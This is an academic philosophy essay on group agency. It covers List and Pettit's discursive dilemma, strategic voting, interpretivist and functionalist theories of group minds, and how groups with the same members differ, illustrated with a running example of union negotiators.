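A different voting rule won't necessarily help, because List and Pettit prove that a whole class of procedures must sometimes fail. They consider a group of at least two people and an agenda, which is the set of propositions the group has to judge. The agenda contains at least p, q, "p and q", and the negations of these. Each member accepts some of the propositions, and her judgments have three properties:

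- They are complete: for every proposition on the agenda, she accepts either it or its negation.
- They are consistent: she never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- They are deductively closed: if what she accepts entails some other proposition on the agenda, she accepts that one too.

An aggregation procedure takes one such set of judgments from each member and returns a set for the group. List and Pettit put three conditions on it:

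- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of members' judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition and every combination of judgments.

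According to the theorem, no aggregation procedure that meets all three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The result follows because, under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. Suppose a group has an even number of members, and half accept "p and q" while the other half accept its negation. The group must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

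A group with an odd number of members can consist of the three negotiators plus pairs of members, where one member of each pair accepts p, q and "p and q" and the other rejects all three. Among the negotiators, p, q and the negation of "p and q" have two supporters each. Every added pair gives each of these propositions one more supporter, so their support stays equal and the group must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, deductive closure makes it accept both "p and q" and its negation. If it accepts none, completeness makes it accept "p and q", and deductive closure then makes it accept p, which contradicts the assumption that it accepts none.

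This proof doesn't assume majority voting, so the theorem also covers rules that require two-thirds or even unanimity. It doesn't show that groups contradict themselves often, since most votes may never produce the troublesome pattern. It also covers only yes-or-no judgments, whereas the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about groups deals with utilities.

### What a group can give up

To avoid the dilemma, a group has to give up one of the conditions or one of the properties. List and Pettit see little hope in giving up consistency or deductive closure, because such conflicting judgments could hardly guide anyone's actions.

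List showed that majority voting is safe for an odd number of people if they can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The group's judgments are then those of the person in the middle. Our negotiators can't form such a line. Carla is the only one who rejects p, Ada is the only one who rejects q, and Ben is the only one who accepts "p and q", so all three would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion sometimes brings people's views closer together, but as Moen reports in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021), List and Pettit doubt that even a panel of experts can count on this.

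The group could instead let one person decide, or let a board of directors step in whenever the votes clash. This breaks anonymity and restores consistency, but List and Pettit object that it is undemocratic and wastes what the other members know.

A group can also have no view on some questions. If there are k questions, the group stays consistent as long as it accepts only propositions that more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each accepted proposition, so all the dissenters together are fewer than the whole group. At least one member therefore accepts everything the group accepts, and since that member is consistent, the group is too. With three questions the threshold is more than two-thirds, which for three negotiators means unanimity. They disagree on all three questions, so the union would have no view about the hospital's finances, the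 nurses' mood or its own demand.

List and Pettit came to prefer giving up systematicity, which means treating some questions differently from others. If the negotiators vote only on the premises, p and q, the union accepts whatever follows. It then holds out for six per cent, although Ada and Carla both think it shouldn't. With more premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that all its members reject. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will buy it if the danger is serious, the guard effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Each premise therefore has a majority, and the company buys the guard although all three workers oppose it.

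This procedure needs agreement about which propositions are the premises. Someone who is certain that a strike would ruin the union may take that as a premise and conclude that p or q must be false.

If the union decides by a vote on the conclusion, the negotiators vote directly on whether to hold out, and the union doesn't hold out. It then has to reject p or q or both, and needs another rule to settle which to reject. Without one, it can act but can't give its reasons. The union could also pick the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the negotiators' votes, but here that leads to a tie, because making everybody agree with Ada, with Ben or with Carla takes four changes in each case.

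A group can also assign different questions to different members, and List and Pettit allow for this division of labour in their 2011 book on group agency. The group then gives up anonymity as well as systematicity. Suppose Ada, who understands accounts, decides whether the hospital can pay, and Carla, who runs the branch meetings, decides whether the nurses would strike. Both say yes, so the union holds out. Ada and Carla have together committed the union to a demand that both think is a mistake, because each doubts the other's answer.

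Finally, the members can vote and then revise the result if it is inconsistent. In what List and Pettit call a straw-vote procedure, they take a further vote on which revision to make. The negotiators could drop p, drop q, or accept "p and q" after all. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, warns that a vote between three or more revisions can produce a cycle, in which each revision loses to another. Different pairs of the three negotiators might prefer accepting "p and q" to dropping p, dropping p to dropping q, and dropping q to accepting "p and q".

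| What the union does | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a majority vote on each question | yes | yes | no |
| Requires unanimity | no view | no view | no view |
| Lets the premises decide | yes | yes | yes |
| Lets the conclusion decide | at least one of p and q is "no" | at least one of p and q is "no" | no |
| Leaves p to Ada and q to Carla | yes | yes | yes |
| Revises after a straw vote | depends on the second vote | depends on the second vote | depends on the second vote |

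### The argument for autonomy

There are only four consistent ways to answer all three questions: yes to everything, no to everything, Ada's answers, or Carla's answers. With the negotiators divided as they are, each of these includes at least one answer that most of them reject, so the union can't avoid an unpopular view by changing its procedure if it is to answer all three questions consistently.

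List and Pettit's case that some groups are agents in their own right, taken from both the 2002 paper and the later book, goes roughly like this:

1. An agent needs judgments that are consistent, and complete enough to act on.
2. A group has no judgments except those it forms through its members and the way they are organised.
3. No procedure that treats all members alike and all propositions alike can guarantee such judgments for every combination of members' views.
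4. In real groups, members' views vary too much for anyone to exclude the troublesome combinations, and a dictator is a poor solution.
5. So a group that is to act reliably as an agent has to treat some propositions differently from others, and will sometimes hold views that most of its members reject.
6. We therefore can't explain what such a group thinks and does just by looking at what its members think, and have to treat the group itself as an agent.

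The last step is the most doubtful. If the votes on the premises decide the outcome, anybody who knows the rule and how Ada, Ben and Carla voted on p and q can work out that the union will hold out. This explains the union's decision in terms of its members, even though we can't derive the union's view on every question from the members' views on that same question. Ada doesn't form her own views one question at a time either. She rejects "p and q" because of what she thinks about q.

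List and Pettit have a better reason for the last step: two groups whose members think exactly alike can still reach different conclusions. The same three negotiators hold out under one procedure and settle under another. This is mainly what they mean by a group's autonomy. The group doesn't exist apart from its members and depends on them entirely, but nobody can keep track of its attitudes by following theirs alone, much as nobody can predict what a friend will order for lunch by following her neurons. The comparison is rather strained for a committee of three, but more convincing for a hospital with thousands of staff and dozens of committees that rely on one another's decisions.

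Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. According to Pettit, people become a group agent by undertaking to reason as one, but it seems only an existing agent could undertake this. One answer is that the founders can do it by acting jointly. Before the union has any judgments of its own, Ada, Ben and Carla could share an intention, in Bratman's sense, to adopt a voting rule.

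### Groups without consistent reasons

Flanagan accepts the aggregation results but thinks they support a different conclusion from List and Pettit's. The results show that a group's intentions can't always be both rational and fixed by a rule that starts from the members' attitudes. List and Pettit conclude that no simple rule fixes the intentions, because they keep the requirement that the intentions be rational. Flanagan instead keeps the rule and concludes that group agency isn't fully rational.

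Flanagan's argument depends on how people find out what a group intends. Ada can tell people what she intends, so nobody needs to know how her brain produced the intention. The union can't speak for itself, and a press officer who speaks on its behalf first has to find out what it intends. Flanagan thinks the only way to do this is to look at how the members voted and apply the union's rule. If he is right, every group intention that we can identify comes from a rule. Such rules don't guarantee rationality, so some of those intentions won't fit the group's beliefs.

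Courts seem to support Flanagan's view. In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater* (US Supreme Court, 1949), Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result". The majority vote for the judgment didn't fit the majority views on the reasons for it, but people still say that the Court decided the case. Flanagan does suggest standards for group agents, but only minimal ones, such as having no circular preferences. We would hesitate to ascribe an intention to a group that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

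Votes and rules may not be the only way to find out what a group wants. The hospital's managers may know from ten years of disputes that the union will strike over night shifts but not over parking, even if they have no idea how it counts its votes. Members can also authorise somebody to do more than report the group's position. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, holds that the members of a group agent follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice that they construct together. If the union has authorised Ada to state its position, her statement makes it the union's position. Flanagan could answer that this is also a rule, but the union can be as consistent under it as Ada is.

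His more modest point seems right, though, that a group can decide to do something without having a consistent set of reasons for it, as Bratman's medical charity does.

### Members who misreport their views

List and Pettit's argument also assumes that members vote honestly. Moen argues that they often have reason not to, and that once they vote strategically, treating the group as an agent hides the real explanation of what it does.

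Suppose the union votes on the premises and derives its conclusion from the results. If everybody votes honestly, it will hold out for six per cent, which Ada thinks is a mistake because she doubts that the nurses would strike. She expects Ben to vote yes on both premises and Carla to vote yes on q. She can get the conclusion she wants by voting no on p, although she believes p is true.

| | p | q | p and q |
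|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | yes | yes | yes |
| Ada | no (she believes yes) | no | no |
| Carla | no | yes | no |
| The union | no | yes | no |

The union now settles for less. Its official view is also that the hospital can't afford six per cent, although two of its three negotiators think it can.

Moen uses a distinction that Franz Dietrich and List draw between members who care most about the conclusion and members who care most about the reasons. If Ada and Carla care most about the conclusion, the union settles under either procedure. They vote honestly when the union votes on the conclusion, and misreport a premise when it votes on the premises. Suppose instead that Ada cares most about getting the union to accept p, and Carla about getting it to accept q. The union then holds out under either procedure. They vote honestly when the union votes on the premises. When it votes on the conclusion,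 each votes against her own judgment to hold out, because this commits the union to the premise she cares about. In these cases what the members care about determines the result, whichever procedure the union uses. Moen has removed List and Pettit's best reason for ascribing autonomy to groups.

The procedure is still part of the explanation. Ada lies about p only because the group's conclusion is derived from the votes on the premises, so understanding her vote requires knowing the rule. Moen can accept this, since he treats the procedure as part of the surroundings in which members act. He also grants that if members simply preferred to vote honestly, the procedure would determine what the group thinks, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to make sense of it. His argument therefore depends heavily on how often people in real groups misreport their views, which can't be established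 from the incentives and invented committees he uses.

He also thinks that strategic voting can stop a group from being an agent, because an agent's beliefs should generally be true. In his example, all three members of a party's policy committee believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two of them oppose any policy to cut emissions, so they vote against every premise that would support one. The party therefore denies something that all three know to be true. If we treated the party as a rational agent with access to the evidence, we would expect it to accept that greenhouse gases cause warming, so we have to look at the members to see why it doesn't. But people also refuse to believe things that would force them to act against their wishes. An observer who treated the party as an agent with a strong dislike of climate policy might have predicted its denial quite easily.

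### A vote cast for another group

Moen assumes that strategic voters all want their group to share their own view on the matter they care about most, so a member who accepts p, q and "p and q" has no reason to lie. In his cases, strategic votes also lead to outcomes that most members favour. A member with a loyalty outside the group might have a reason to lie even if they accept all three propositions, and their strategic vote might lead to an outcome that most members don't favour.

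Suppose a strong turnout at a branch meeting convinces Ada that the nurses would strike after all, so she now agrees with Ben about everything. Majorities accept p, q and "p and q", and there is no dilemma. But the council would have to fund the raise, and Ada, as a councillor, wants to keep spending flat, so she votes no on p even though she believes it. Carla sincerely votes no too, so p is defeated and the union abandons a demand that two of its three negotiators believe in. The union would be even more exposed to Ada's conflict of interest if it had left the question to her alone. It would have chosen her because she understands the hospital's accounts, and she may understand them so well because she sits on the council.

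Moen points out that strategic voters needn't be selfish, since they may be doing what they think best for their group. Ada may be doing this for the council. If so, the council's goal helps explain what she did, and therefore what the union did, so looking at individuals hasn't yet removed group goals from the explanation. Moen would then have to explain the council's goal by the preferences of the councillors, some of whom may have other loyalties.

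A clever voting rule can't remove the opportunity to manipulate a vote. Suppose the propositions are connected, and the procedure has to handle every combination of views, give complete and consistent results, and never respond to a change in votes by moving the opposite way. Dietrich and List prove that only a dictatorship then leaves no opportunity for manipulation. Because the opportunity does no harm if nobody wants to use it, List and Pettit suggest fitting the procedure to what members care about, or encouraging a culture in which people approve of honest voting and disapprove of tactical voting.

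Moen replies that if the procedure merely fits what members already want, their preferences still determine the result. A culture of honesty works only if members know one another's real views, want one another's approval, and disapprove of misreporting. They are unlikely to disapprove when most of them like the outcome. Ada's position makes such a culture even harder to sustain. The negotiators would disapprove of her vote on p, but her fellow councillors might be grateful for it. If Ben asks why she thinks the hospital can't pay, she can say that she has seen figures she isn't free to discuss, and Ben can't easily tell whether this is true.

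### Useful fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, concludes that groups aren't really agents, although it is often useful to talk as if they were. He relies on a principle of parsimony, that we shouldn't ascribe more of a mind to something than we need to explain its behaviour. Besides strategic voting, he cites the power of whoever sets the agenda. If Ada sets it and asks only whether to hold out, the answer is no. If she asks about the premises p and q and lets the votes on them settle the matter, honest voting produces a yes. Either way, the result may be the one Ada planned, even though the union seems to have made up its own mind.

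Pettit had already answered three earlier versions of this view in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014). The first is that talk of what a union wants is a metaphor for what its members want, as the philosopher Anthony Quinton thought. The second, which Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, is that the agency really belongs to a particular person or set of people who act for the group. The third is that group agents are a convenience of theory, as when scholars of international relations model states as players in a game without believing that states have minds.

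Pettit uses the discursive dilemma to answer Hobbes, who held that when an assembly represents a group, the voice of the majority counts as the voice of all. Majorities can accept p and accept q but reject "p and q", and then someone has to do more than count votes before the group has a position. Pettit also rejects the view that group agents are only a convenience of theory, by appealing to Dennett's test of reliable prediction. On this test, if attributing beliefs and goals to a group reliably predicts what it does, those beliefs and goals are real.

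Moen agrees that Hobbes was wrong about majorities, but thinks individuals still control the result by voting tactically and setting agendas. He denies that successful prediction is enough for real agency when there is a more accurate explanation in terms of members. He also rejects the comparison with neurons, because members scheme, unlike neurons. This difference explains why looking at members so often helps, but it isn't obvious that having agents as parts prevents a thing from being an agent.

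Pettit's *Five elements of group agency*, published directly after Moen's paper in the journal *Inquiry* in 2025, instead emphasises how a group is organised to decide what to do. Pettit compares a corporation with strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about how they are organised determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A corporation has procedures for deciding what to do in many situations, and it can keep using them when its staff change. Its members must knowingly go along with these procedures, though some may do so only because they need the wages.

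This suggests a reply to Moen. Ada's motives may explain one vote, but we can't use them to predict what the union will do after she retires. If the union keeps pursuing better pay in much the same way whoever negotiates for it, then by treating it as an agent we learn something we would miss by studying Ada. If its policy changes every time a negotiator with different outside loyalties joins, Moen's approach looks better. Groups that share many members may well differ in this respect.

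Corver (2025), in *Explaining collective agency*, offers realists a way to accept much of Moen's evidence. Corver is an interpretivist, who thinks that a group has the beliefs and goals that a good interpreter would ascribe to it. Other interpretivists have treated groups as black boxes, whose inner workings the interpreter can ignore. Corver argues that an interpreter should look inside, and that the main evidence for what a group believes and intends should be what the members involved in its internal processes believe and intend. On this view, Ada's false vote gives an interpreter who knows about it a reason to doubt that the union believes the hospital can't pay, despite the union's official statement, but it needn't show that the union isn't an agent.

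## Different groups with the same members

Whether an interpreter may look inside a group matters most when two groups have the same members. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla, the three negotiators who make up the union's pay committee, are also the only members of its strike-fund committee. Both committees must decide whether the union should hold out for six per cent, and each person holds the same opinions as before in both. The pay committee votes on the premises and accepts the proposal, while the fund committee votes on the conclusion and rejects it.

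List and Pettit's point that members' attitudes don't fix a group's attitudes is harder to reject when the same three people sit on both committees on the same afternoon. If two groups disagreed and had different members who thought alike, a sceptic could look for some hidden difference between the people. Only the pay committee can sign a deal with the hospital, and only the fund committee can release strike pay, so they are two committees and not one that contradicts itself. Something other than their members distinguishes them, and philosophers disagree about whether an outside observer could always find it.

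### What an observer can see from outside

Strohmaier (2019), in *Two theories of group agency*, uses groups like these to decide between two views of what it takes for a group to have beliefs and goals. According to *interpretivism*, a group has certain beliefs and goals if and only if an ideal interpreter, who knows everything the group does, would successfully predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it. Strohmaier attributes this view to the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen and to List and Pettit. According to *functionalism*, which he attributes to Bryce Huebner and Brian Epstein, a group has beliefs and goals if and only if it has inner states that play the right causal roles. For example, the belief that it is raining is whatever state responds to signs of rain and, together with a wish to stay dry, leads its owner to take an umbrella. A full definition would also describe the wish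 to stay dry by its causes and effects, so that no mental words were left. Such a definition doesn't require neurons, so a firm could have beliefs too.

List and Pettit call themselves functionalists, but Strohmaier counts them as interpretivists. They hold that we should decide what to ascribe to a system by how it performs, and that its inner make-up is at most indirect evidence of how it will perform.

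Interpretivism and functionalism differ only if some of what happens in a group doesn't count as its behaviour. For a person, the skull is a rough boundary, so an interpreter may use anything the person does but not the firing of their neurons. A group has no such boundary, and an interpreter can't ignore everything its members do, because a library team can reshelve books only if somebody carries them. Strohmaier proposes that a member's behaviour is outward behaviour of the group if and only if it engages with something outside the group. Shelving a book counts, but a discussion about where the book belongs doesn't, because the members are dealing only with one another. He argues that if interpreters could use such discussions, interpretivism would hardly differ from functionalism.

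Critics of interpretivism have usually relied on science fiction. Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio so that it behaves like anybody else. Interpretivism seems to imply that this body has beliefs. Defenders can reply that everyday psychology was never meant for such cases, so Strohmaier uses an ordinary example, the committees of a philosophy department.

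Suppose a department chooses each committee by drawing five names from an urn, then puts the names back. By chance, the teaching committee and the public engagement committee get the same five members. Everything these five do outwardly is then the outward behaviour of both committees. If they circulate a text about teaching methods, the signature shows which committee meant to send it. But if the teaching committee secretly decides to disrupt lectures by hiding alarm clocks in the building, an observer sees only five people buying and hiding clocks, and can't tell from this which committee is acting.

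An interpretivist can answer that the teaching committee would own up if asked, and that this disposition is a fact about its behaviour. So Strohmaier changes the example. A university rule now lets each committee dissolve itself or the other merely by intending to. At a joint session, a member announces that each committee intends to end itself if a coin lands heads, and to end the other if it lands tails. The coin lands heads and both committees cease to exist. Nobody could have discovered the intentions by asking beforehand, because the coin hadn't landed, and afterwards no committee is left to ask. Yet all five people know that each committee ended itself. The coin is arguably outside the group, but Strohmaier notes that an arbitrary choice by the members would work just as well.

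He considers four replies an interpretivist might give. The first is that there was only ever one group, but the committees had different duties, and a single group can't both have and lack the same duty. The second is that there is no fact about which committee intended what, but everyone at the meeting would give the same account. The third is that the committees had no intentions, but it is hard to deny that they had any, since they are about as ordinary and rational as groups get. The fourth is to count the committees' deliberations as outward behaviour, but this removes what made interpretivism distinctive.

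A functionalist can look at what happened in the meeting. Strohmaier suggests that a group's intention may need a causal connection to the group's representation of itself. In the example, each committee would have its own self-representation, which exists in how the members think about what they are deciding, and each would be connected to only one of the intentions. In a single person, the self-representation would be a state of the brain, so the same definition could cover people and groups. Strohmaier admits that functionalists would need independent reasons for this condition, and he doesn't offer a complete definition.

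The condition works only if the members know which committee they are acting as. Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla go straight from one committee's agenda to the other's, and afterwards Ben thinks the fund committee made the last decision while Carla thinks the pay committee did. In that case, examining what the members think is no more help in identifying which committee decided than watching what they do.

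The example also requires a strange sort of intention, one that destroys its owner at once. In Bratman's theory, intentions make their owners look for means and rule out conflicting plans. An intention of this sort does neither, so it may be better to say that the committees issued two decrees than that they formed intentions. A functionalist who thinks that intentions are states with the role Bratman describes has as much reason as an interpretivist to doubt the example.

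### Acts that belong to a role

Interpretivists can do better by describing outward behaviour more finely. Strohmaier's distinction between inner and outer behaviour needs sharpening anyway, as he partly concedes by leaving that task to interpretivists. Taken literally, it makes everything Ada does with outsiders the union's behaviour, even buying a sandwich. The problem is worse for groups that merely overlap. Because Ada is also a councillor, the council would count as bargaining with the hospital whenever she does so for the union.

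An interpretivist can avoid both results by counting as a group's behaviour only what members do in their roles in that group. The union's rules authorise Ada to bargain with the hospital and the council's rules don't, so the bargaining is the union's behaviour, not the council's. An observer who knows the rules can tell this without attending a meeting of either group.

Strohmaier insists that an interpreter has to describe a group's behaviour before ascribing mental states to the group, since the behaviour is supposed to be the basis for ascribing them. "Ada acted for the union" can meet this requirement if it means only that the members elected her as a negotiator and that she was speaking in a session called for negotiations. An observer can establish these facts before forming any view about what the union wants. If it means instead that the union wanted her to do it, the description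 already contains a goal.

Roles are enough to separate our two committees, because outsiders deal with each of them under its own name and on its own business. Roles don't help in the coin case, since nobody outside the meeting ever saw either committee act. An interpretivist could accept that there is no fact of the matter in such a case, or follow Corver and let the interpreter consider what happens inside the meeting, which Strohmaier would regard as functionalism. Strohmaier's argument therefore defeats interpretivism based only on behaviour, but if interpretivists also consider roles, the argument works only in cases like the coin, and few real committees leave so little evidence of what they do.

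### What a group consists of

If roles and rules separate the two committees, a theory of what groups are has to account for those roles and rules. The simplest theory, that a group is the sum of its members, does not. Strohmaier (2019), in *Group Membership and Parthood*, describes a reading group and a chess club that always have the same members. In the classical theory of parts and wholes, sums with the same parts are the same sum, so the two clubs would be one. But the clubs can differ, for example if the department lets only the reading group book its rooms. Treating groups as sums also implies that a reading group can't survive the loss of a member, because the remaining members make up a different sum.

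Fine (2020) adds in *The Identity of Social Groups* that a plain sum has no structure. A country declares war when its leader does, and a company declares bankruptcy when its chief financial officer does. If the country and the company were only sums of their parts, it would be hard to explain why those particular parts have this power.

One alternative is that the members make up a group without being identical to it, much as clay makes up a statue. Harris (2019), in *How Individuals Constitute Group Agents*, argues that people constitute a group of a certain kind by having the structure characteristic of that kind. On this view, Ada, Ben and Carla constitute both a pay committee and a fund committee because they stand in the relations that each committee requires.

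In Fine's more detailed version, a married couple is John and Mary standing in the relation of marriage. He calls such a whole a *rigid embodiment*. A family can gain members, so it is a *variable embodiment*, which has a principle that determines who and what makes it up at each time. After a birth, the same principle picks out one more child, and the family is still the same family. Two different committees can have the same members at a given time because different relations connect those members. Fine also allows buildings to be parts of groups, so groups with the same members need not have the same parts. If all the fellows of All Souls College go on holiday to Corsica, the college stays in Oxford because its building determines its location.

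Pagano (2023), in *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, defends the unpopular view that a group is many things rather than one. The usual objection is that if a group simply is its members, different groups can't have the same members. Pagano replies that a group is a plurality of roles, which people play. For example, the Boston Red Sox consists of roles such as pitcher and catcher. If the Red Sox and a philosophy department had the same members, they would still be different groups, since nobody pitches as a member of the department or teaches philosophy as a member of the team. What a role involves also depends on a wider system, which is the league for the Red Sox and the college for the department.

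The pay committee and the fund committee are easy to distinguish by either structure or roles, because they have different rules and different jobs. It is harder to distinguish two teams, the Needles and the Bandages, that Ada, Ben and Carla enter in the local pub's quiz league. The teams have the same members and the same positions, they play the same part in the same league, and Ada is captain of both. They are still two teams, since the Needles might come third and the Bandages last. Harris's view explains why the three people constitute a quiz team, but it isn't obvious how the structure characteristic of quiz teams could explain why they constitute two. Pagano sees the general problem, that different groups might share a structure as well as members, and sets it aside in a footnote. She could say that captain of the Needles and captain of the Bandages are different roles, but they are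 different only if the teams are already different.

Fine discusses a case that suggests a better answer. Suppose a department's rules say that a committee can last more than a year only if the department agrees. The grievance committee then continues to exist partly because the department has decided that this very committee should, so explaining what the committee is requires mentioning the committee itself. Fine suspects that this circularity is harmless, because the committee enters the explanation only as something that people think about. Similarly, there are two quiz teams because somebody registered two, and everyone in the league keeps track of them as two. Fine believes that a group is held together largely by its members' shared thought that it is *their* association. This is close to the suggestion that a group's representation of itself determines which intentions belong to it.

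Not every part of a group is a member of it. If Ada is part of the union, her hand is too, because it is part of her, but her hand isn't a member. Strohmaier proposes that a member of a group is a part of it that is an agent and has an appropriate designation to contribute to the group's functioning. If members didn't have to be agents, the authorities could appoint stones to the Supreme Court. If they didn't need a designation, people in a smaller group would automatically be members of any larger group it joined. In an example from Katherine Hawley, the members of the Haberdashers' Union are individual haberdashers, and the members of the Congress of Haberdashers' Union Chapters are the union's local chapters. The same people make up both bodies, but no haberdasher is a member of the Congress. Contributing to a group isn't enough for membership either, since a hand that holds the door open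 for a reading group contributes to it but isn't a member.

*Constituted Group Agents* (2026) argues that every account of this type fails, because a part of a part is also a part of the whole, while membership doesn't pass down in this way. It extends the objection to Harris, on the grounds that his notion of constitution also relies on parts. Strohmaier already accepts that parthood passes down, and denies only that being a part is enough for membership. So the objection should trouble mainly those who find it absurd that Ada's hand is part of the union at all. The designation is the useful condition for overlapping groups, because it can differ between them. Ada belongs to the union and the council on different terms, since the union designates her to bargain and the council designates her to vote on budgets.

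### What holds a group agent together

A pub quiz team has members, structure and roles, but few people would call it an agent. For a group to be an agent, something has to unify what it does. Philosophers have proposed at least three candidates, which lead to very different descriptions of Ada.

Tuomela distinguishes groups by their *ethos*, the central aims and features that their members collectively accept. John and Jane form a group agent when they jointly intend to paint their house. If they also start a book club and a band, they belong to three group agents, because the groups differ in ethos and activity. If Jean joins the painting and John drops out, the painting team continues. Tuomela thinks such agents are partly fictitious, because real reasoning requires a brain, but they have real effects through the people who act as their members.

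This account fits Ada's case. The union aims at better pay, the hospital at treating patients and the council at running the town, and she can accept all three aims. They would remain three agents even if every nurse sat on the council. But the philosopher Lewis-Martin objects that Tuomela's account requires far more knowledge and agreement than large organisations have. A cleaner at the hospital may never have thought about what the hospital is for, and machines that can't accept an aim may do part of its work. The idea of a shared ethos fits the union's negotiators better than it fits the hospital.

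In Carol Rovane's view, an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to rational unity, which means resolving conflicts among a set of beliefs, accepting what follows from them, ranking options consistently, and trying to do what is best all things considered. The size of the agent depends on whether "all things" covers the thoughts of one person, of several people, or only some of one person's thoughts. Human beings are born with a capacity for agency, but unity takes effort, which they make for the sake of projects that require it.

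Rovane's example is a philosophy department that has to decide what its doctoral students should study. If the members merely vote, they can only tell a student who questions a requirement that the vote went that way. To give a better answer, they have to pool everything they each think about the matter in a single deliberation. Those thoughts then belong to the department's point of view. Each person's remaining thoughts, such as those about a marriage or a research project, belong to an agent somewhat smaller than a human being. Rovane doesn't think this division is a failure of rationality, because each agent can be perfectly rational.

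On this account, whether the pay committee and the fund committee are one agent or two depends on what Ada, Ben and Carla are committed to making coherent, not on the committees' membership or rules. The committees form one agent with a contradiction to resolve if the three are committed to making the union's whole policy on the strike coherent, and two agents that disagree if they are committed only to coherence within each committee.

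Ada becomes several agents, or parts of them. Her thoughts about the pay claim belong to the union, those about the budget belong to the council, those about staffing the ward belong to the hospital, and the rest belong to a smaller agent. When the council secretly cuts the grant, the union isn't irrational for continuing to demand six per cent, because the news was never part of its point of view. Similarly, in Brown's example, a university department doesn't have evidence of harassment merely because one of its members does. Ada also doesn't have to make the union's plans consistent with the council's, unless she is also committed to a project that requires unity across her whole life.

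Rovane allows one clear exception to this splitting, which she finds in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's idea of the general will. If a group exists only as a means to its members' ends, each member can pursue the group's goals as part of her own life without being split. A union that only raised its members' pay might come close to this, but a hospital wouldn't, because it exists for its patients.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that a human being must be unified at any one time because she has only one body to act with. Rovane answers that coordinating a body doesn't require rational unity, since other animals do it without any. That seems right about moving limbs, but less convincing about choosing where to go. Suppose that on Saturday the union wants Ada on the picket line and the council wants her at its open day across town. Something has to decide where her body goes, and to decide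 well it has to weigh both groups' reasons. The obvious candidate is Ada. Rovane could reply that this gives Ada a project that requires more unity, but anyone who has to fit two demanding roles into one schedule has that project.

Lewis-Martin's own test comes from the enactive approach, which explains agency by how living things keep themselves going. An agent must be an individual that sets itself apart from its surroundings through its own activity, whether or not anyone is watching. A system does this if it meets two requirements. It must be *operationally closed*, meaning that its processes produce and sustain one another, as when A sustains B, B sustains C, and C sustains A. Its processes must also be *precarious*, meaning that each would run down without the others. A plant's roots, stem and leaves meet both requirements. The sun is outside the system because it helps to sustain the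 plant, but the plant doesn't sustain it.

John and Jane fail the test when they paint their own house, because Jane can carry on if John hurts his back. They might pass if they started a firm in which John found the customers and Jane did the painting. She would have nothing to paint without his bookings, and the firm would earn nothing without her work. A committee that depends on the union for its tasks and money would probably fail and be more like an organ of the union. The test doesn't require beliefs, and Lewis-Martin regards even bacteria as agents, so a group could pass it without being an agent by List's definition.

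All three of Ada's groups seem to pass. The hospital's wards depend on its pharmacy and its pay office, which would have no purpose or income without the wards. The union's dues pay for negotiators, who win the raises that give nurses a reason to pay dues. The council pays its officials from the taxes they collect.

Under this test, one person's activity can belong to two of these systems. Ada's shifts help keep the wards open, and the hospital's wages keep her coming to work. Her shifts also earn the money for her union dues, and the union's last pay deal is one reason she hasn't taken a job elsewhere. So her shifts help sustain both the hospital and the union, and both organisations help keep her working those shifts.

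But the hospital and the union then form a larger system that also passes. We can draw an arrow from one process to another whenever the first helps to sustain the second, and call a set of processes closed if one can get from any of them to any other by following arrows within the set. If two closed sets share a process, such as Ada's shifts, the arrows lead from every process in either set to the shared one, and from there to every process in both sets. The two sets together are therefore closed, so Ada's shifts make the hospital and the union a single self-sustaining system, even when they argue bitterly about her pay.

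One could try to avoid this by counting only the largest closed sets as individuals, but then no two individuals could share a process, because two closed sets that share a process combine into a larger one. The hospital and the union would therefore not count as two individuals. The alternative is to allow self-sustaining systems to overlap and to contain one another, as a body contains living cells, and to accept that the hospital and the union together are also an individual.

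The parts of these systems are processes, not people, which helps a little in telling the groups apart. Ada's bargaining can belong to the union and her votes on the budget to the council, so the two groups can share Ada without sharing anything she does. But they still merge if each indirectly sustains the other. The council's grant pays for nurses' wages, the wages pay for union dues, and the union's campaign each autumn helps to keep the hospital open, which keeps the nurses in town and paying the council's taxes. Lewis-Martin lists the threat of union action among the outside constraints on a corporation, but in Ada's town the test gives no clear reason to put the union outside the hospital.

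Passing the test isn't enough for agency even in the enactive approach, because an agent must also act on its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals or norms. If the hospital and the union are not one agent during the spring pay talks, it must be because they share no goal at that time, and the fact that they sustain each other doesn't settle whether they share one.

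## Whether a coalition can act as one utility maximiser

Economists usually describe an agent's goals with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. An expected utility maximiser picks the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. A coalition is any set of agents that can coordinate what they do, whether or not it is a group agent. If a coalition and its members are all expected utility maximisers, and the coalition never goes against a preference that all its members share, a theorem from 1955 shows that the coalition can have only a few possible goals.

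### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's theorem concerns choices between lotteries, where everybody agrees how likely each outcome is. The version in *Measure of Morality* (2025) makes these assumptions:

- Each member maximises expected utility, and so does the group.
- The possible outcomes are varied enough to include every combination of utilities for the members.
- If every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. This is called Pareto indifference.
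- If at least one member prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the group prefers the first. This is called strong Pareto.

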